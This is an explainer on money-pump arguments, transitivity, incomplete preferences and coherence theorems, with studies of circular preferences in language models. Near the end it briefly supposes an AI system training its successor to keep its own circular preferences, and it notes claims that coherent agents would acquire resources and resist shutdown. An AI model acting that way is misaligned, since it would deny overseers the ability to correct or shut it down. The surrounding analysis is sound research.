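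*Rational choice* discusses a money pump by Rabinowicz that also works on this agent. On each of three mornings, the trader offers to swap A for C, C for B or B for A, at a price of one cent. If the agent refuses, the trader still makes an offer the next morning. The final result depends only on how many swaps the agent accepts.

| Swaps accepted | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final result | A | C and 1¢ less | B and 2¢ less | A and 3¢ less |

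The agent prefers each result to the one on its left, so on the third morning it will accept the swap whatever it has done before. On the second morning it foresees this, so it is choosing between one more swap and two, and it prefers two. On the first morning it foresees accepting both later swaps, so it is choosing between two swaps and three, and it prefers three. It ends up with A and 3¢ less, although it could have kept A without paying. Foresight doesn't help because each refusal only moves the agent one place to the left, to a result it likes less.

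An agent that can keep to a plan can escape the pump by deciding at the start to swap once and refuse the later offers, even though it would by then prefer to accept them. *Rational choice* describes another escape. Suppose the agent, choosing directly from all four results, would accept any of them except A and 3¢ less. It can then refuse the swap on the first morning, because at most two swaps remain and it is certain to get a result it finds acceptable. In both cases the agent sometimes refuses a swap even though it prefers the option offered to the one it has. The pump therefore counts against circular preferences only in an agent that always acts on its preferences between two options.

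### Acyclicity, transitivity and Suzumura consistency

Every swap in the classic money pump requires a strict preference, so the pump supports acyclicity but not full transitivity. An agent with A ≻ B and B ≻ C violates transitivity if it prefers C to A, but also if it is indifferent between A and C or has a preferential gap between them.

A trader can also exploit the indifferent agent. Suppose the agent starts with C, pays $1 for B and then pays another $1 for A. Because A and C tie, it will swap A for C plus one cent, which leaves it with C again and $1.99 poorer. If the agent instead has a gap between A and C, the extra cent need not make it prefer C, so the trader can't be sure that it will make the last swap. An agent with a gap could still lose money by arbitrarily picking C over A and then paying $2 to trade back up to A. But if it foresees those payments, it knows that its first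 choice is between A and A with $2 less, so it takes A.

Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, defends a condition that treats indifference and preferential gaps differently. Preferences are Suzumura consistent if, whenever X₁ ≽ X₂ ≽ … ≽ Xₙ, the agent does not strictly prefer Xₙ to X₁, where ≽ means "at least as preferred as". This condition is weaker than transitivity and stronger than acyclicity, as the four possible relations between A and C show when A ≻ B ≻ C.

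| Preference between A and C | Acyclic | Suzumura consistent | Transitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| C ≻ A | No | No | No |
| C ~ A | Yes | No | No |
| C ∥ A | Yes | Yes | No |
| A ≻ C | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Preferences are Suzumura consistent exactly when they can be extended to a complete and transitive ranking without reversing any of them. Suzumura consistency and transitivity differ only for agents with gaps in their preferences.

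Bradley illustrates the difference with a teacher who knows three students' marks only as ranges.

| | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

The teacher treats overlapping ranges of marks as equal. She ranks Ann above Bob because Ann is clearly better at maths and their English marks overlap. She ranks Bob and Carol equally because each is clearly better than the other at one subject. Ann and Carol overlap in both subjects, so she does not rank them. Transitivity would require her to rank Ann above Carol, and Bradley thinks she may reasonably decline to. The example depends on counting Bob and Carol as tied. But one more mark in English would probably not make Bob better than Carol overall, which suggests a gap in the ranking rather than a tie. If so, the teacher's ranking is transitive.

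Acyclicity has another justification that doesn't involve a trader. An agent might follow the rule of choosing an option only if it prefers no other available option to it. Bradley notes that for finite sets of options, this rule always permits at least one choice if and only if the agent's strict preferences are acyclic. If an agent with A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A has to choose from all three, the rule permits no choice, because the agent prefers another option to each one.

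### The case for circular preferences

Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, argues that circular preferences can be reasonable when two considerations matter and one of them is not linear. In his example, Fred can have pizza for $2, spaghetti for $4 or saltimbocca for $6. The more expensive the dish, the more he likes its taste. A price difference of $2 hardly matters to him, but $4 matters a great deal. He therefore prefers spaghetti to pizza and saltimbocca to spaghetti, but pizza to saltimbocca. Baumann gives each comparison a score for taste and a score for money, and adds them.

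| Comparison | Taste | Money | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaghetti instead of pizza | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| Saltimbocca instead of spaghetti | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| Pizza instead of saltimbocca | −0.6 | +0.799 | +0.199 |

All three totals are positive, so Fred's preferences are circular. Baumann argues that Fred is not at fault, because whatever he chooses, he likes another option better, and nobody can be obliged to do the impossible. Citing transitivity against him would assume the principle in dispute. Baumann does think it irrational to have circular preferences among fruits when only their taste matters, since nothing explains the circle.

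Fred is still vulnerable to a money pump. If the restaurants charged him ten cents each time he changed his mind, he would have spent $6 after 60 changes without eating. He considers only the difference between two options at a time, so each charge would hardly affect his choice and he would not notice the total.

*Rational choice* offers a defence that considers series of choices. It counts an agent's choices as rational if, in every possible series, they lead only to results the agent would have accepted when choosing directly from everything available. The idea is that an agent that fails this test can see, by its own standards, what is wrong with its choices. For example, two people, Nora and Sam, might have the same circular preferences between pairs but choose differently from all three options.

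| Menu | Nora takes | Sam takes |
|---|---|---|
| a, b | a | a |
| b, c | b | b |
| a, c | c | c |
| a, b, c | a or b | a |

Suppose Sam and Nora must first pick between two restaurants, one serving a and c and the other serving b and c. Sam would take c at the first and b at the second, so he can't get a, the only one he would choose if offered all three at once. His choices are irrational by this test. Nora can go to the restaurant that serves b, where she would take b, which is acceptable to her. She can keep b available in the same way in any series of choices among the three, because she chooses a or b from every menu that includes b.

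Nora's choices are still odd, because she will take b when c is also on the menu but not when only a and b are. *Rational choice* accepts that this is strange but denies that it is irrational, because nobody can show Nora a series of choices that leaves her with something she would have rejected. This is the stronger defence of circular preferences, since it answers the money pump directly. It is less useful to a firm that deploys a learned agent, because the firm will judge the results by its own standards. If the agent finds a loss of $3 acceptable and the firm does not, the firm has a reason to remove the circular preferences.

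### How an agent's construction settles the matter

If an agent gives each option a score that does not depend on the other options, and always picks the highest, its preferences cannot be circular. A circle would require A's score to exceed B's, B's to exceed C's and C's to exceed A's. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) points out that the same holds for the Bradley–Terry formula that most reward models use.

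An agent that compares options in pairs is not guaranteed to have transitive preferences. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* describes a preference model that represents each response as a vector and computes a score for each pair. The only constraint is that swapping the two responses reverses the score's sign, which allows circular preferences. For example, if each response were a clock hand that beat any hand less than half a turn ahead of it, a hand at 12 would beat one at 4, which would beat one at 8, which would beat the one at 12.

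Choosing by a majority of criteria can also produce circular preferences. Suppose the delivery agent compares three new routes two at a time, and prefers whichever route is better on at least two of three criteria.

| Route | Hours | Bill | Chance of late delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 4 | $200 | 5% |
| E | 6 | $100 | 8% |
| F | 9 | $150 | 2% |

D beats E on time and reliability, E beats F on time and cost, and F beats D on cost and reliability. The agent's preferences are therefore circular (D ≻ E ≻ F ≻ D), even though each criterion alone ranks the routes consistently. The rule satisfies Pareto dominance, because a route that is at least as good on every criterion and better on one cannot lose the vote. But if a booking site charges $1 per change, the agent will switch from D to F, from F to E and from E back to D, and end up with the same route for $203. A designer who tested the agent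 only for dominance in single choices would miss the cycle.

The circle arises because a vote doesn't measure how much better one route is than another. If an hour costs the firm $20 and each percentage point of lateness costs $5, the totals are $305 for D, $260 for E and $340 for F. These totals rank the routes E, D, F, with no circle.

Numerical scores are not enough to prevent circular preferences if they depend on the menu. Suppose that, on each criterion, the agent gives the best route on the menu 1 point, the worst 0, and the others a proportional score in between.

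| Route | Hours | Bill | Lateness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| E | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 1.6 |
| F | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

E wins when all three routes are available. If F becomes unavailable, D gets 2 points and E gets 1, so the agent switches to D. With only two routes available, this method always agrees with the majority vote, so it produces the same circular preferences.

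A language model's preference between two options can depend on what other options are offered, because the model computes new scores for every prompt. Buchanan and Foster found that adding a clearly worse third portfolio to the menu could change how strongly a model favoured one of the original two. The order of preference was more stable than its strength, so they expect such effects to alter choices mainly when a model favours two options almost equally.

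### Measurements in language models

A language model's construction doesn't rule out circular preferences across separate questions, so researchers have to measure how often they occur. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had 23 models compare 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. Each question asked the model to choose between two outcomes by answering "A" or "B". The researchers asked in both orders, usually ten times per prompt, and combined the answers, then checked random triples of outcomes for circles. Circles became much rarer as models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose, and the rate fell below 1% for the largest models. A model that chose between each pair with equal probability would produce a circle in 25% of triples, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are circular.

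Those models only stated preferences between hypothetical outcomes. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models from ten providers choose between two tasks and then start on the chosen one. One experiment used 200 Quora-style questions, and the other used 180 tasks from GDPval, a collection of realistic work assignments. On the questions, more capable models were less likely to have circular preferences (correlation −0.67).

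Many of the models also had a strong bias toward either the first or the second option listed. The most extreme, Llama 3.3 70B, favoured the first work assignment by odds of 257 to 1. Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis without the models that would choose one position at least 76% of the time when the options were otherwise equal. On the questions, the correlation weakened to −0.60 across the remaining 14 models, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. On the work assignments, the correlation was −0.25 across the remaining 13 models, which is indistinguishable from chance. Part of the trend may therefore reflect weaker models' position bias. Models that reason before answering had much less of this bias on average.

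Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, tested ten older Llama models on gambles from experiments with people. In one set, the gambles ranged from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. There were five sets of five gambles, six ways of writing the amounts and probabilities, and 60,000 choices in all. The researchers tested two versions of transitivity for agents that choose with some randomness:

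- Weak stochastic transitivity: if the model picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it picks A over C at least half the time.
- The mixture model: each answer comes from a complete and transitive ranking, which the model draws at random. For any three options, the chance of picking A over B plus the chance of picking B over C, minus the chance of picking A over C, is then at most 1.

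Neither version implies the other. Suppose a model makes each choice by drawing one of the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B with equal probability. It picks A over B, B over C and C over A two-thirds of the time each, which violates weak stochastic transitivity but fits the mixture model. The vote among delivery routes had the same majorities, with criteria instead of rankings. A model that picks A over B and B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 60% of the time, satisfies weak stochastic transitivity but does not fit the mixture model.

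Song and colleagues found substantial evidence against transitivity in 11 of 600 statistical comparisons. Ten were violations of the mixture model, and seven came from a single language model, Llama 3 8B Instruct. All 11 came from models with additional training for conversation or instructions, and none from the base models. The additional training didn't necessarily harm consistency, because a base model that answers almost at random picks each gamble about half the time and so passes both tests.

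The mixture model resembles Chawla and colleagues' explanation for the inconsistencies they found in seven models. Their test, strong stochastic transitivity, is stricter than a requirement that preferences not be circular, so their many violations do not contradict the low rates of circular preferences in *Utility Engineering*. But they also found circular preferences. When asked whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

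Chawla and colleagues also tested whether several rankings predict a model's answers better than one. They repeatedly set aside a fifth of the pairs, fitted rankings to the rest and predicted the answers they had set aside. In most cases, a mixture of up to five rankings predicted at least as well as a single ranking, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and the half-lives of isotopes. Some of the rankings look more like confusion than competing values. For DeepSeek-R1 14B, two of the inferred rankings put Denver third among 50 US cities by population, while the most common one put it 41st. The researchers acknowledge that noise that affects several comparisons at once could produce similar patterns, and that they have no independent evidence for the separate rankings.

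### What forced choice and position bias do to the figures

All of these experiments require the model to pick one option, which can make an agent with transitive preferences appear to have circular ones. The delivery agent from earlier prefers route A to A− and has a gap between B and each of them. It always takes A over A−. If it picks at random when it has a gap, it takes A− over B half the time and B over A half the time. It makes both of these choices a quarter of the time, and an observer then records A ≻ A− ≻ B ≻ A.

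The effect of position bias depends on how researchers combine the answers. For example, a model might ignore the content and always pick the first option.

| Study | Treatment of order | How this model would appear |
|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Averages the answers from both orders | Indifferent between everything |
| Song and colleagues | Pools the answers from both orders | Satisfies both versions of transitivity |
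| Wang and colleagues | Randomises the order and uses the observed choice | Circular in about a quarter of triples |

Mazeika and colleagues defend averaging over the two orders of the options by arguing that models pick a fixed letter to express indifference. GPT-4o chose "A" in both orders when the options were $3,000 and a car, but consistently chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Averaging also made the models' other choices easier to predict. These results are good evidence that position bias can coexist with real preferences. They do not establish indifference, because the model could be unable to rank the car against a wide range of amounts between $1,000 and $10,000. To find out, the researchers would have to check whether the model still chooses the same letter in both orders when the amount is $3,100.

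Wang and colleagues prefer to keep the biased models in their analysis, because circular choices are incoherent whatever causes them. They are right about the money pump, since a trader who controls the order of the options can exploit a model that favours the first one. Averaged figures are more useful for finding out whether a model has a stable ranking apart from the bias.

### Training towards a transitive ranking

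Fine-tuning can move a model towards transitive choices if all the target answers come from one ranking. When Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B towards two attitudes to risk, they calculated each portfolio's value as its expected return minus a constant times its average squared return. This gives every portfolio a single number, so the target answers can't be circular. However, the trained model answers each question separately, so transitivity is not guaranteed for portfolios unlike those in the training data.

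Mazeika and colleagues trained the same model to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly. For each of 12,746 questions about pairs of outcomes, six simulated citizens with profiles based on US census data voted for the outcome they preferred. The researchers used about 80% of the questions for training, with each outcome's share of the vote as the target probability. The training reduced the model's political bias, including in new scenarios. However, majority preferences can be circular even when every voter is consistent, and this training treats each question separately. If the assembly preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, the training would teach the model the same circular preferences.

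A designer could prevent this by first fitting one score to each outcome and calculating the targets from those scores. But Song and colleagues note that enforcing weak stochastic transitivity or the mixture model could make a system inflexible, because for five options only 12% of all possible patterns of choice probabilities satisfy the former and only 5% fit the latter. Removing a circle also means overruling at least one of the comparisons in it. For example, if an hour is priced at $20 and a percentage point of lateness at $5, the delivery agent picks E over D, although D is faster and more reliable.

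## What the expected-utility theorems prove about agents that avoid losses

The money pump for circular preferences is the simplest case of a more ambitious argument. Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on the risks of advanced AI, argued that an AI system that avoids such losses in general will be an expected-utility maximiser, whatever its designers intended. In outline:

1. An agent whose choices do not maximise the expectation of any utility function will, in some situations, follow a dominated strategy.
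2. Sufficiently advanced AI agents will not follow dominated strategies.
3. Therefore, the choices of sufficiently advanced AI agents will maximise the expectation of some utility function.

The conclusion matters to AI safety because researchers often infer from it that such an agent would pursue its goals persistently, acquire resources and resist shutdown. The conclusion is only about how the agent acts, so it could be true of a system that contains no explicit utility function.

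### The argument in its strongest form

Arbital's version, by Yudkowsky, starts from what an agent wants instead of from axioms. A hospital administrator has $100 million and wants only to save as many lives as possible. The options include a $1 million liver transplant that saves one life and a $100,000 dialysis machine that saves three. If the administrator pays for the transplant and turns down the machine, the same money could have saved more lives. If no rearrangement of the budget would save more, the decisions fit a single price per life. The administrator accepts options that save lives for less than that price and rejects those that cost more per life. The administrator need not have a price in mind or value money for its own sake. The result is only approximate when some options are too large for the remaining budget.

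The same reasoning applies to goods with no agreed exchange rate, and so to agents with preferential gaps. Suppose the delivery agent pays $24 to save an hour on Monday and refuses to pay $16 to save an hour on Tuesday. Each decision is permissible on its own, because the firm values an hour at anything from $15 to $25. But together they save one hour for $24 when the agent could have saved one for $16. If the agent knew about both offers in advance, it followed a dominated strategy. To rule out such losses over a long series of small decisions, it has to act as if an hour had one price throughout. That price can be anywhere in the range, and the agent could use a different one for the next series.

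To extend the argument to uncertainty, Arbital adapts a pair of choices known as the Allais paradox.

| | Gamble A | Gamble B |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | $1 million for certain | 90% chance of $5 million |
| Second choice | 50% chance of $1 million | 45% chance of $5 million |

Most people take A in the first choice and B in the second. But the second choice is the same as a 50% chance of facing the first and otherwise getting nothing, so the independence axiom requires picking the same option in both.

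Suppose a switch is set to A, and a coin toss will decide whether the agent plays the gamble from the first choice or gets nothing. Before the toss, the agent pays a cent to move the switch to B. If it wins the toss, it faces the first choice and pays another cent to move the switch back to A, so it is two cents worse off than if it had left the switch alone.

An agent that looks ahead avoids this loss, because it foresees that it would move the switch back. But it can lose a cent in another way. Suppose the switch is already at B and the agent can move it for free after the toss. The agent wants B now and foresees that it will later choose A, so it pays a cent to lock the switch. It could have had B for free by leaving the switch alone. An agent with these preferences can avoid both losses if it can keep to a plan.

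Arbital concedes that perfect coherence requires too much computation in complicated problems. But a powerful system will look like an expected-utility maximiser to people who cannot see how it defeats its own aims. This supports a weaker version of the second premise, in which advanced agents avoid the losses that people could detect. Yudkowsky describes these demonstrations as intuitive arguments, not proofs, and thinks the real argument for expected utility is the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem.

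### Representation theorems and Dutch books

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over gambles with known probabilities satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The delivery agent has a gap between routes A and B, so the theorem implies that it is not an expected-utility maximiser. But the theorem does not cover trades or losses, so it does not show that the gap causes the agent to lose anything.

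Leonard Savage proved a similar theorem for agents that are not given any probabilities. He derived a utility function and probabilities from preferences over acts, whose outcomes depend on the state of the world. His axioms again include completeness and transitivity, and losses do not appear in the theorem. The same is true of a related theorem by Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey.

Dutch book arguments concern losses, but their conclusions are about beliefs. Suppose an agent gives snow a probability of 0.6 and no snow a probability of 0.7. It will pay $0.60 for a ticket that pays $1 if it snows and $0.70 for a ticket that pays $1 if it does not. It spends $1.30 and gets back $1 whatever the weather. In general, an agent that will buy or sell any such ticket at a price equal to the probability it gives the event can be made to lose money whatever happens if and only if its probabilities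 violate the axioms of probability.

Arbital gives a more complicated case, which can be applied to a bet on snow and trains. The agent puts a value of 60 cents on a ticket that pays $1 if it snows, and 70 cents on a ticket that pays $1 if the train is late. The second ticket is refunded if it doesn't snow. The agent should therefore value a ticket that pays $1 if both happen at 0.6 × 0.7, or 42 cents, but it values this ticket at 20 cents. A trader sells the agent ten of each of the first two tickets and buys ten of the third from it.

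| Trader's gain from | No snow | Snow, train on time | Snow, train late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow tickets | +$6 | −$4 | −$4 |
| Late-train tickets | $0 | +$7 | −$3 |
| Tickets for both | −$2 | −$2 | +$8 |
| Total | +$4 | +$1 | +$1 |

Dutch book arguments don't rule out circular preferences among routes, because an agent whose probabilities are perfectly consistent can still have them. The arguments also assume that the agent buys and sells each ticket at the same price, an assumption that many people would question, according to Arbital. Suppose the agent will buy a snow ticket for at most 30 cents and sell one for at least 50 cents, and will buy a no-snow ticket for at most 50 cents and sell one for at least 70 cents. It would pay at most 80 cents for the pair and sell the pair for at least $1.20, so a trader can't use the pair to guarantee a profit. The agent has a preferential gap between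 its buying and selling prices.

### The complete class theorem

The complete class theorem connects expected utility with statewise dominance, where one policy dominates another if it does at least as well in every state of the world and better in at least one. If there are finitely many states and policies, and the agent may also choose among policies at random, then a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities that gives every state a positive chance.

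For example, the delivery agent might have to choose a route before it knows whether it will snow. It observes nothing beforehand, so each policy is a route. The firm's profit depends on the weather, and the last three columns show the expected profit for three probabilities of clear weather.

| Policy | Profit if clear | Profit if snow | 20% chance of clear | 40% chance of clear | 80% chance of clear |
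|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | $100 | $0 | $20 | $40 | $80 |
| Train | $40 | $40 | $40 | $40 | $40 |
| Coast road | $50 | $10 | $18 | $26 | $42 |

The coast road beats the train in clear weather and the motorway in snow, so neither dominates it. But tossing a fair coin between the motorway and the train would make an agent $70 on average in clear weather and $20 in snow. This dominates the coast road because it makes more in both kinds of weather, so the coast road is never the best choice, whatever the chance of snow. The train is best if that chance is above 60%, and the motorway is best if it is below. An agent that avoids the coast road therefore acts as if it had a probability for snow, even if it has never estimated one.

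Each result in the two profit columns is a single number, so the agent's preferences over results in the same weather are complete (it can rank any two) and transitive. If the results were hours and bills with no exact exchange rate between them, there might be no single number to put in each cell.

The $70 value for the coin toss, the average of $100 and $40, also relies on the agent valuing a gamble with known odds at its average. The theorem therefore assumes that the agent already maximises expected utility when it knows the weather, and extends this to uncertainty about the weather.

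### The dispute over the first premise

None of these results proves that every agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies. A theorem that did would have to derive all the axioms from the avoidance of dominated strategies. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assume their axioms, as does Savage, and the complete class theorem assumes completeness and transitivity. Omohundro overlooks completeness in his derivation, and so treats an agent without circular preferences as if it ranked all its options.

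Some defenders of the argument reply that this objection is about terminology. On Arbital, a coherence theorem is any result that links avoiding some kind of self-defeating behaviour to some kind of consistency, and such results exist. Suppose an agent has a fixed price for every switch between two routes, which is negative if the agent would have to be paid to switch. If no round trip costs the agent money, its preferences cannot be circular. For example, if it would pay $2 to move from C to B and $1 to move from B to A, it must demand at least $3 to move from A back to C. This is a theorem about avoiding losses, but it rules out only circular preferences, and it assumes completeness by giving the agent a price for every pair of routes.

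Defenders also point out that every theorem has assumptions and that a plain-English summary cannot list them all. They read the first premise as shorthand for a true claim about agents with complete and transitive preferences. They think the more important assumption is that an AI system will have goals at all. This is a reasonable defence of how people have written about the theorems, but anyone predicting that advanced agents will maximise expected utility still needs a reason to expect their preferences to be complete. The two sides largely agree about the mathematics but disagree about whether leaving out completeness was an error.

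### Money pumps for the axioms

Money pumps might repair the argument by showing that an agent loses something whenever it violates an axiom. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) looks for a pump for each of the four axioms. He assumes that the agents know all the offers in advance and reason backwards from the last one. He also assumes decision-tree separability, which means that which choices are rational at any point depends only on what the agent can still reach from there.

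One of these money pumps makes an agent with circular preferences pay on the first offer. For example, the delivery agent favors whichever of two routes is better on most criteria, and so prefers D to E, E to F and F to D. It has already booked D. A trader makes it up to three offers and leaves as soon as it accepts one.

| Offer | If the agent accepts | If the agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First | It keeps D and pays $1 | It gets the second offer |
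| Second | It gets E | It gets the third offer |
| Third | It gets F | It keeps D |

At the third offer, the agent would choose F over D. The second offer is therefore a choice between E and F, and the agent would choose E. The first is a choice between E and D with a $1 charge. The agent prefers D despite the charge, so it pays $1 for a route it could have kept for free.

Some pumps assume that the agent trusts its own later choices even after it has made an irrational one. Gustafsson considers this assumption implausible and shows that this pump doesn't need it. This pump needs only the assumption that the agent stays rational, and expects to stay rational, as long as it has made no irrational choice. An agent that could commit itself to refusing all three offers would still escape, but separability rules this out. Gustafsson defends separability as a requirement of rationality, but to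 predict that AI agents will lose money this way, one would also have to show that their choices will satisfy it.

Transitivity requires more than the absence of cycles of strict preference. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, discusses an earlier proposal by Gustafsson that replaces the options with gambles and applies a dominance principle. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, but is indifferent between B and C and between C and A. The agent can choose among three gambles over three equally likely states.

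| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | A | B | C |
| G₂ | B | C | A |
| G₃ | C | A | B |

G₁ is better than G₂ in state 1 and ties with it in the other two, so statewise dominance requires the agent to prefer G₁. For the same reason, it must prefer G₂ to G₃ and G₃ to G₁. These preferences among gambles are circular, so a trader can exploit them. If the agent had gaps instead of ties, the argument would fail, because statewise dominance applies only if one gamble's outcome is at least as preferred as the other's in every state.

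Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity and independence, and the argument for continuity, all assume that the agent's preferences are complete. The money pump for completeness leads an agent from A to B and then from B to A−, which is worse than A. But the agent's preferences do not require it to make these swaps, and it can avoid the loss by refusing any option worse than one it has already turned down.

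Gustafsson finds only an argument that is almost a money pump for continuity. Suppose a hospital's delivery agent treats the loss of a donor organ as infinitely bad. It would pay $10 to remove a one-in-ten risk of losing the organ, and the same to remove a one-in-a-billion risk. Even the second payment, which may look extravagant, removes a risk, so the agent doesn't suffer a certain loss. The hospital might even want an agent like this. Mathematicians have also developed versions of expected-utility theory without continuity, so an agent that violates the axiom can still be modeled formally.

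### Whether advanced agents would avoid these losses

The prediction also depends on the premise that advanced agents will not follow dominated strategies. The argument for this premise is that developers work hard to make AI systems competent, the market favours competent systems, and AI increasingly helps to build its successors. If wasting money on circular trades makes a system less competent, these pressures should make such losses less common.

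But competitive pressure hasn't removed such vulnerabilities from human institutions. Many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. Either nobody exploits this or the advantages of voting outweigh the losses. Intelligence doesn't obviously bring coherence either. Some animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than people do, perhaps because people notice more differences between options and so have more preferences to keep consistent.

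An agent loses nothing to a money pump unless it encounters the right series of offers. An exploiter would have to know the agent's preferences and control things it wants. Lying to the agent or using better information about the market might be easier, and expected-utility maximisers are vulnerable to both. Satisfying the axioms is also difficult, because calculating expected utility over a detailed description of the world is computationally intractable, so an agent must simplify its description or approximate the calculation. Developers could put the effort of satisfying the axioms into teaching the agent to detect fraud instead.

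An AI system that trains its own successor might have a reason to preserve its circular preferences. Suppose it prefers D to E, E to F and F to D, and could train a successor that prefers D to F instead. That successor would pay to replace F with D, which the original system considers worse than F.

These points are compatible with a weaker prediction, that pressure for competence probably pushes agents to avoid large, frequent losses. Such agents may behave roughly like expected-utility maximisers in situations where those losses arise. The strength of this pressure depends on how developers train the agents. To predict behaviour, it may also be enough that an agent acts as if its preferences were complete, whether or not they are.

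### Utility functions over whole histories

Another objection is that the requirement to maximise expected utility is too easy to meet, because the theorems do not restrict what an outcome can be. If an outcome is an entire history, including every action the agent takes, then any behaviour maximises some utility function.

To construct one, take any agent that always does the same thing in the same situation, where its situation includes everything that has happened to it so far. Give each possible history h a utility as follows:

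- u(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one the agent would take in that situation;
- u(h) = 0 otherwise.

Whatever the environment does, the agent's behaviour produces a history with utility 1. No other behaviour can do better, so the agent maximises expected utility under every possible set of probabilities.

A utility function over histories can also represent the choices of the agent that pays $1 each to swap D for F, F for E and E for D. The function gives utility 1 to accepting all three offers and 0 to the other seven possible combinations of responses. Ranking gambles by their chance of producing the history with utility 1 satisfies all four axioms. By this ranking, the agent gets its most preferred history and has not followed a dominated strategy, although it ends with the same route it started with and $3 less. A less artificial function might give F a high value only after the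 first offer, E only after the second and D only after the third.

The axioms constrain preferences at a single time, but an observer sees choices made at different times. If an outcome includes the time and everything that happened earlier, the agent never faces the same choice twice, so no record of its actions can violate transitivity. The first premise is then true only because it applies to no agents. The conclusion is also true, but it doesn't imply that an agent will save money, acquire resources or resist shutdown.

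The argument forbids nothing unless it limits which differences between outcomes can matter. Gustafsson proposes treating two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. On this view, the delivery agent can't escape a money pump by claiming to dislike "D for an extra $1 when I could have kept D for free" more than "D for an extra $1". Gustafsson argues that caring about this difference is irrational, but an AI system might care about it anyway.

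*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) defends the link between coherence and goals against the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. Grace calls a system goal-directed if it is "consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely". Coherence could plausibly push an agent toward such behavior if it already cares about results such as deliveries and money, since each wasted dollar leaves it with less of what it wants. Coherence would not push an agent that values only its own pattern of actions this way, because such an agent wastes nothing by its own standards.

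Informative predictions therefore need evidence about what AI systems will value. For example, an agent that gains one unit of utility for every game of chess won, at any time and place, would have a reason to acquire more computers and to keep running, but this prediction depends much more on the content of the goal than on the axioms. To predict what AI systems will value, one might study what current training methods produce, or argue that simple utility functions are more likely because they are easier to compute.

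The agent's probabilities need limits too. In the snow example, even someone who knows that the agent wants to maximise profit can rule out only the coast road, because the motorway and the train are each best for some chance of snow. The firm can rule out more by supplying a forecast. It can also require the agent not to waste hours or dollars, then test the agent's choices against that standard without first establishing what the agent values.

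## Sequences of choices by agents with incomplete preferences

An agent with preferential gaps can end up with a dominated result without acting against a preference. Suppose the delivery agent has booked route A (ten hours, $100). A broker offers to swap it for route B (six hours, $180). If the agent accepts, the broker then offers to swap B for A−, which costs $10 more than A. The agent has preferential gaps between A and B and between B and A−, so it may accept both swaps. It would then have A− when it could have kept A.

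This is called the single-souring money pump because one option returns in a slightly worse form. Each swap makes sense at some hourly rates, but no single rate justifies both.

| Swap | Effect | Worthwhile if an hour is worth |
|---|---|---|
| A for B | 4 hours less, $80 more | More than $20 |
| B for A− | 4 hours more, $70 less | Less than $17.50 |
| Both | Same hours, $10 more | Never worthwhile |

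An agent that tosses a fair coin over each swap will end up with A− a quarter of the time.

The pump for circular preferences is forcing, because at every step the agent prefers the choice that leads to its loss. The single-souring pump is non-forcing, because the agent's preferences allow each swap but never require it. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, calls an agent unexploitable if no forcing pump works on it, and opportunistic if no non-forcing pump does either. An agent can be unexploitable without foresight. Even if it looks only at the current offer, it is safe from forcing pumps if it knows what each offer contains and its preferences are Suzumura consistent, since no chain of "at least as preferred" steps can then lead it back to something worse. Whether an agent is opportunistic depends on how it chooses when it has no preference, which its preferences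 alone do not determine.

### Remembering what was turned down

One simple rule is to swap only for something strictly preferred. An agent following this rule keeps A in the example above. But suppose it starts with A−, and the broker offers B and then, if the agent accepts, A. This is the single-sweetening money pump. The agent always refuses B, because it doesn't strictly prefer B to A−, so it is never offered A, which it does prefer to A−.

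The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes a different policy, under which an agent that has turned down an option will not later choose anything it strictly disprefers to that option. The agent may swap A for B, but it then refuses to swap B for A−. This refusal does not conflict with its preferences, because it does not prefer A− to B.

Thornley argues that the policy never requires an agent to act against a preference, given three assumptions:

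- The agent's strict preferences are transitive.
- The agent knows in advance which offers it will receive.
- The agent can reason backwards from the last offer.

Suppose the agent prefers Y to Z, has turned down X, and now has to choose between Y and Z. The policy would make it act against its preference if it ruled out Y but not Z. Transitivity prevents this. The policy rules out Y only if X ≻ Y, which together with Y ≻ Z implies X ≻ Z, so the policy rules out Z too. An agent that foresaw being left with two options worse than X would have taken X, so it never has to make this choice. The same reasoning applies to longer series of offers.

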